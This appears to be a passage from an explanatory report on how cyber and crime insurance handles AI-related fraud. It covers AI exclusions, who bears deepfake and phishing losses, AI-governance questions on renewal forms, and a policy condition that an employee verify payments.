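*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into use. CSIS cites a finding that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. These figures cover many kinds of insurance and don't show how many cyber or crime policies exclude criminals' use of AI, such as deepfakes.

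Fenwick describes a standard exclusion, introduced in January 2026, that stops general liability policies from covering injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Some insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to policies covering directors' liability and employment disputes. A business would not normally claim for a stolen payment under any of these policies. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and notes that some insurers have confirmed they cover deepfake fraud. Coalition's *AI Advancements Are Reshaping Cyber Insurance Coverage* warns that some insurers are moving to exclude deepfake impersonation, but doesn't name any.

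The effect of an exclusion in a cyber or crime policy would depend on whose use of AI it applied to. The table applies two invented exclusions to frauds that the policy would otherwise cover.

| Fraud | Exclusion for "the policyholder's use of AI" | Exclusion for "any use of AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of an executive | Still covered | Insurer could refuse |
| Phishing email polished by a chatbot | Still covered | Insurer could refuse if it proved the chatbot's role |
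| Policyholder's AI agent pays a false invoice written by hand | Insurer could refuse | Insurer could refuse |

An AI exclusion would be hard to apply to phishing claims. Under Texas law, the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, as the Fifth Circuit noted in the Blue Compass ruling. Claim files rarely contain proof that the attacker used a chatbot, so even a very broad exclusion might leave most ordinary phishing covered and would mostly affect deepfake victims.

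### What insurers ask at renewal

Insurers also use application forms to decide whom to cover and on what terms. They may ask how a business verifies payment instructions, whether it uses extra login checks and how it protects against ransomware. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI, as a condition of cover.

A customer's answers about its security can change how much an insurer pays. Taft's *Policyholder Files Suit for Cyber Attack* describes a dispute over an extortion sublimit that the insurer would remove if the customer adopted multifactor login. The customer alleges that it did so and told the insurer within 60 days. Coalition's specimen policy also lets it cancel cover for a material misrepresentation in the application.

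A truthful answer can be a poor guide to the risk, because a company that uses extra login checks and confirms new bank details by phone could still be exposed to a service like EvilTokens or to the bank impersonation scam.

Ransomware forms have a similar problem. San Jose (2026), in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask*, points to a shift in how attackers get in. CyberCube thinks even well-intentioned answers about AI are likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that a form completed once goes out of date as a company's use of AI changes. An outside scan might reveal that a company uses Anthropic's model Claude, but not whether Claude drafts newsletters or pays invoices. CyberCube therefore recommends frequent observation from inside the company, with its consent. This would give insurers better information, but many small businesses may not want to grant that much access.

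Automated payments could also create a gap in cover under an existing condition. Intact's endorsement requires "an Employee" to verify the instruction. If a company lets an AI agent both check and pay its invoices, the insurer could argue that the company had not met this condition, however carefully the agent checked the invoices.
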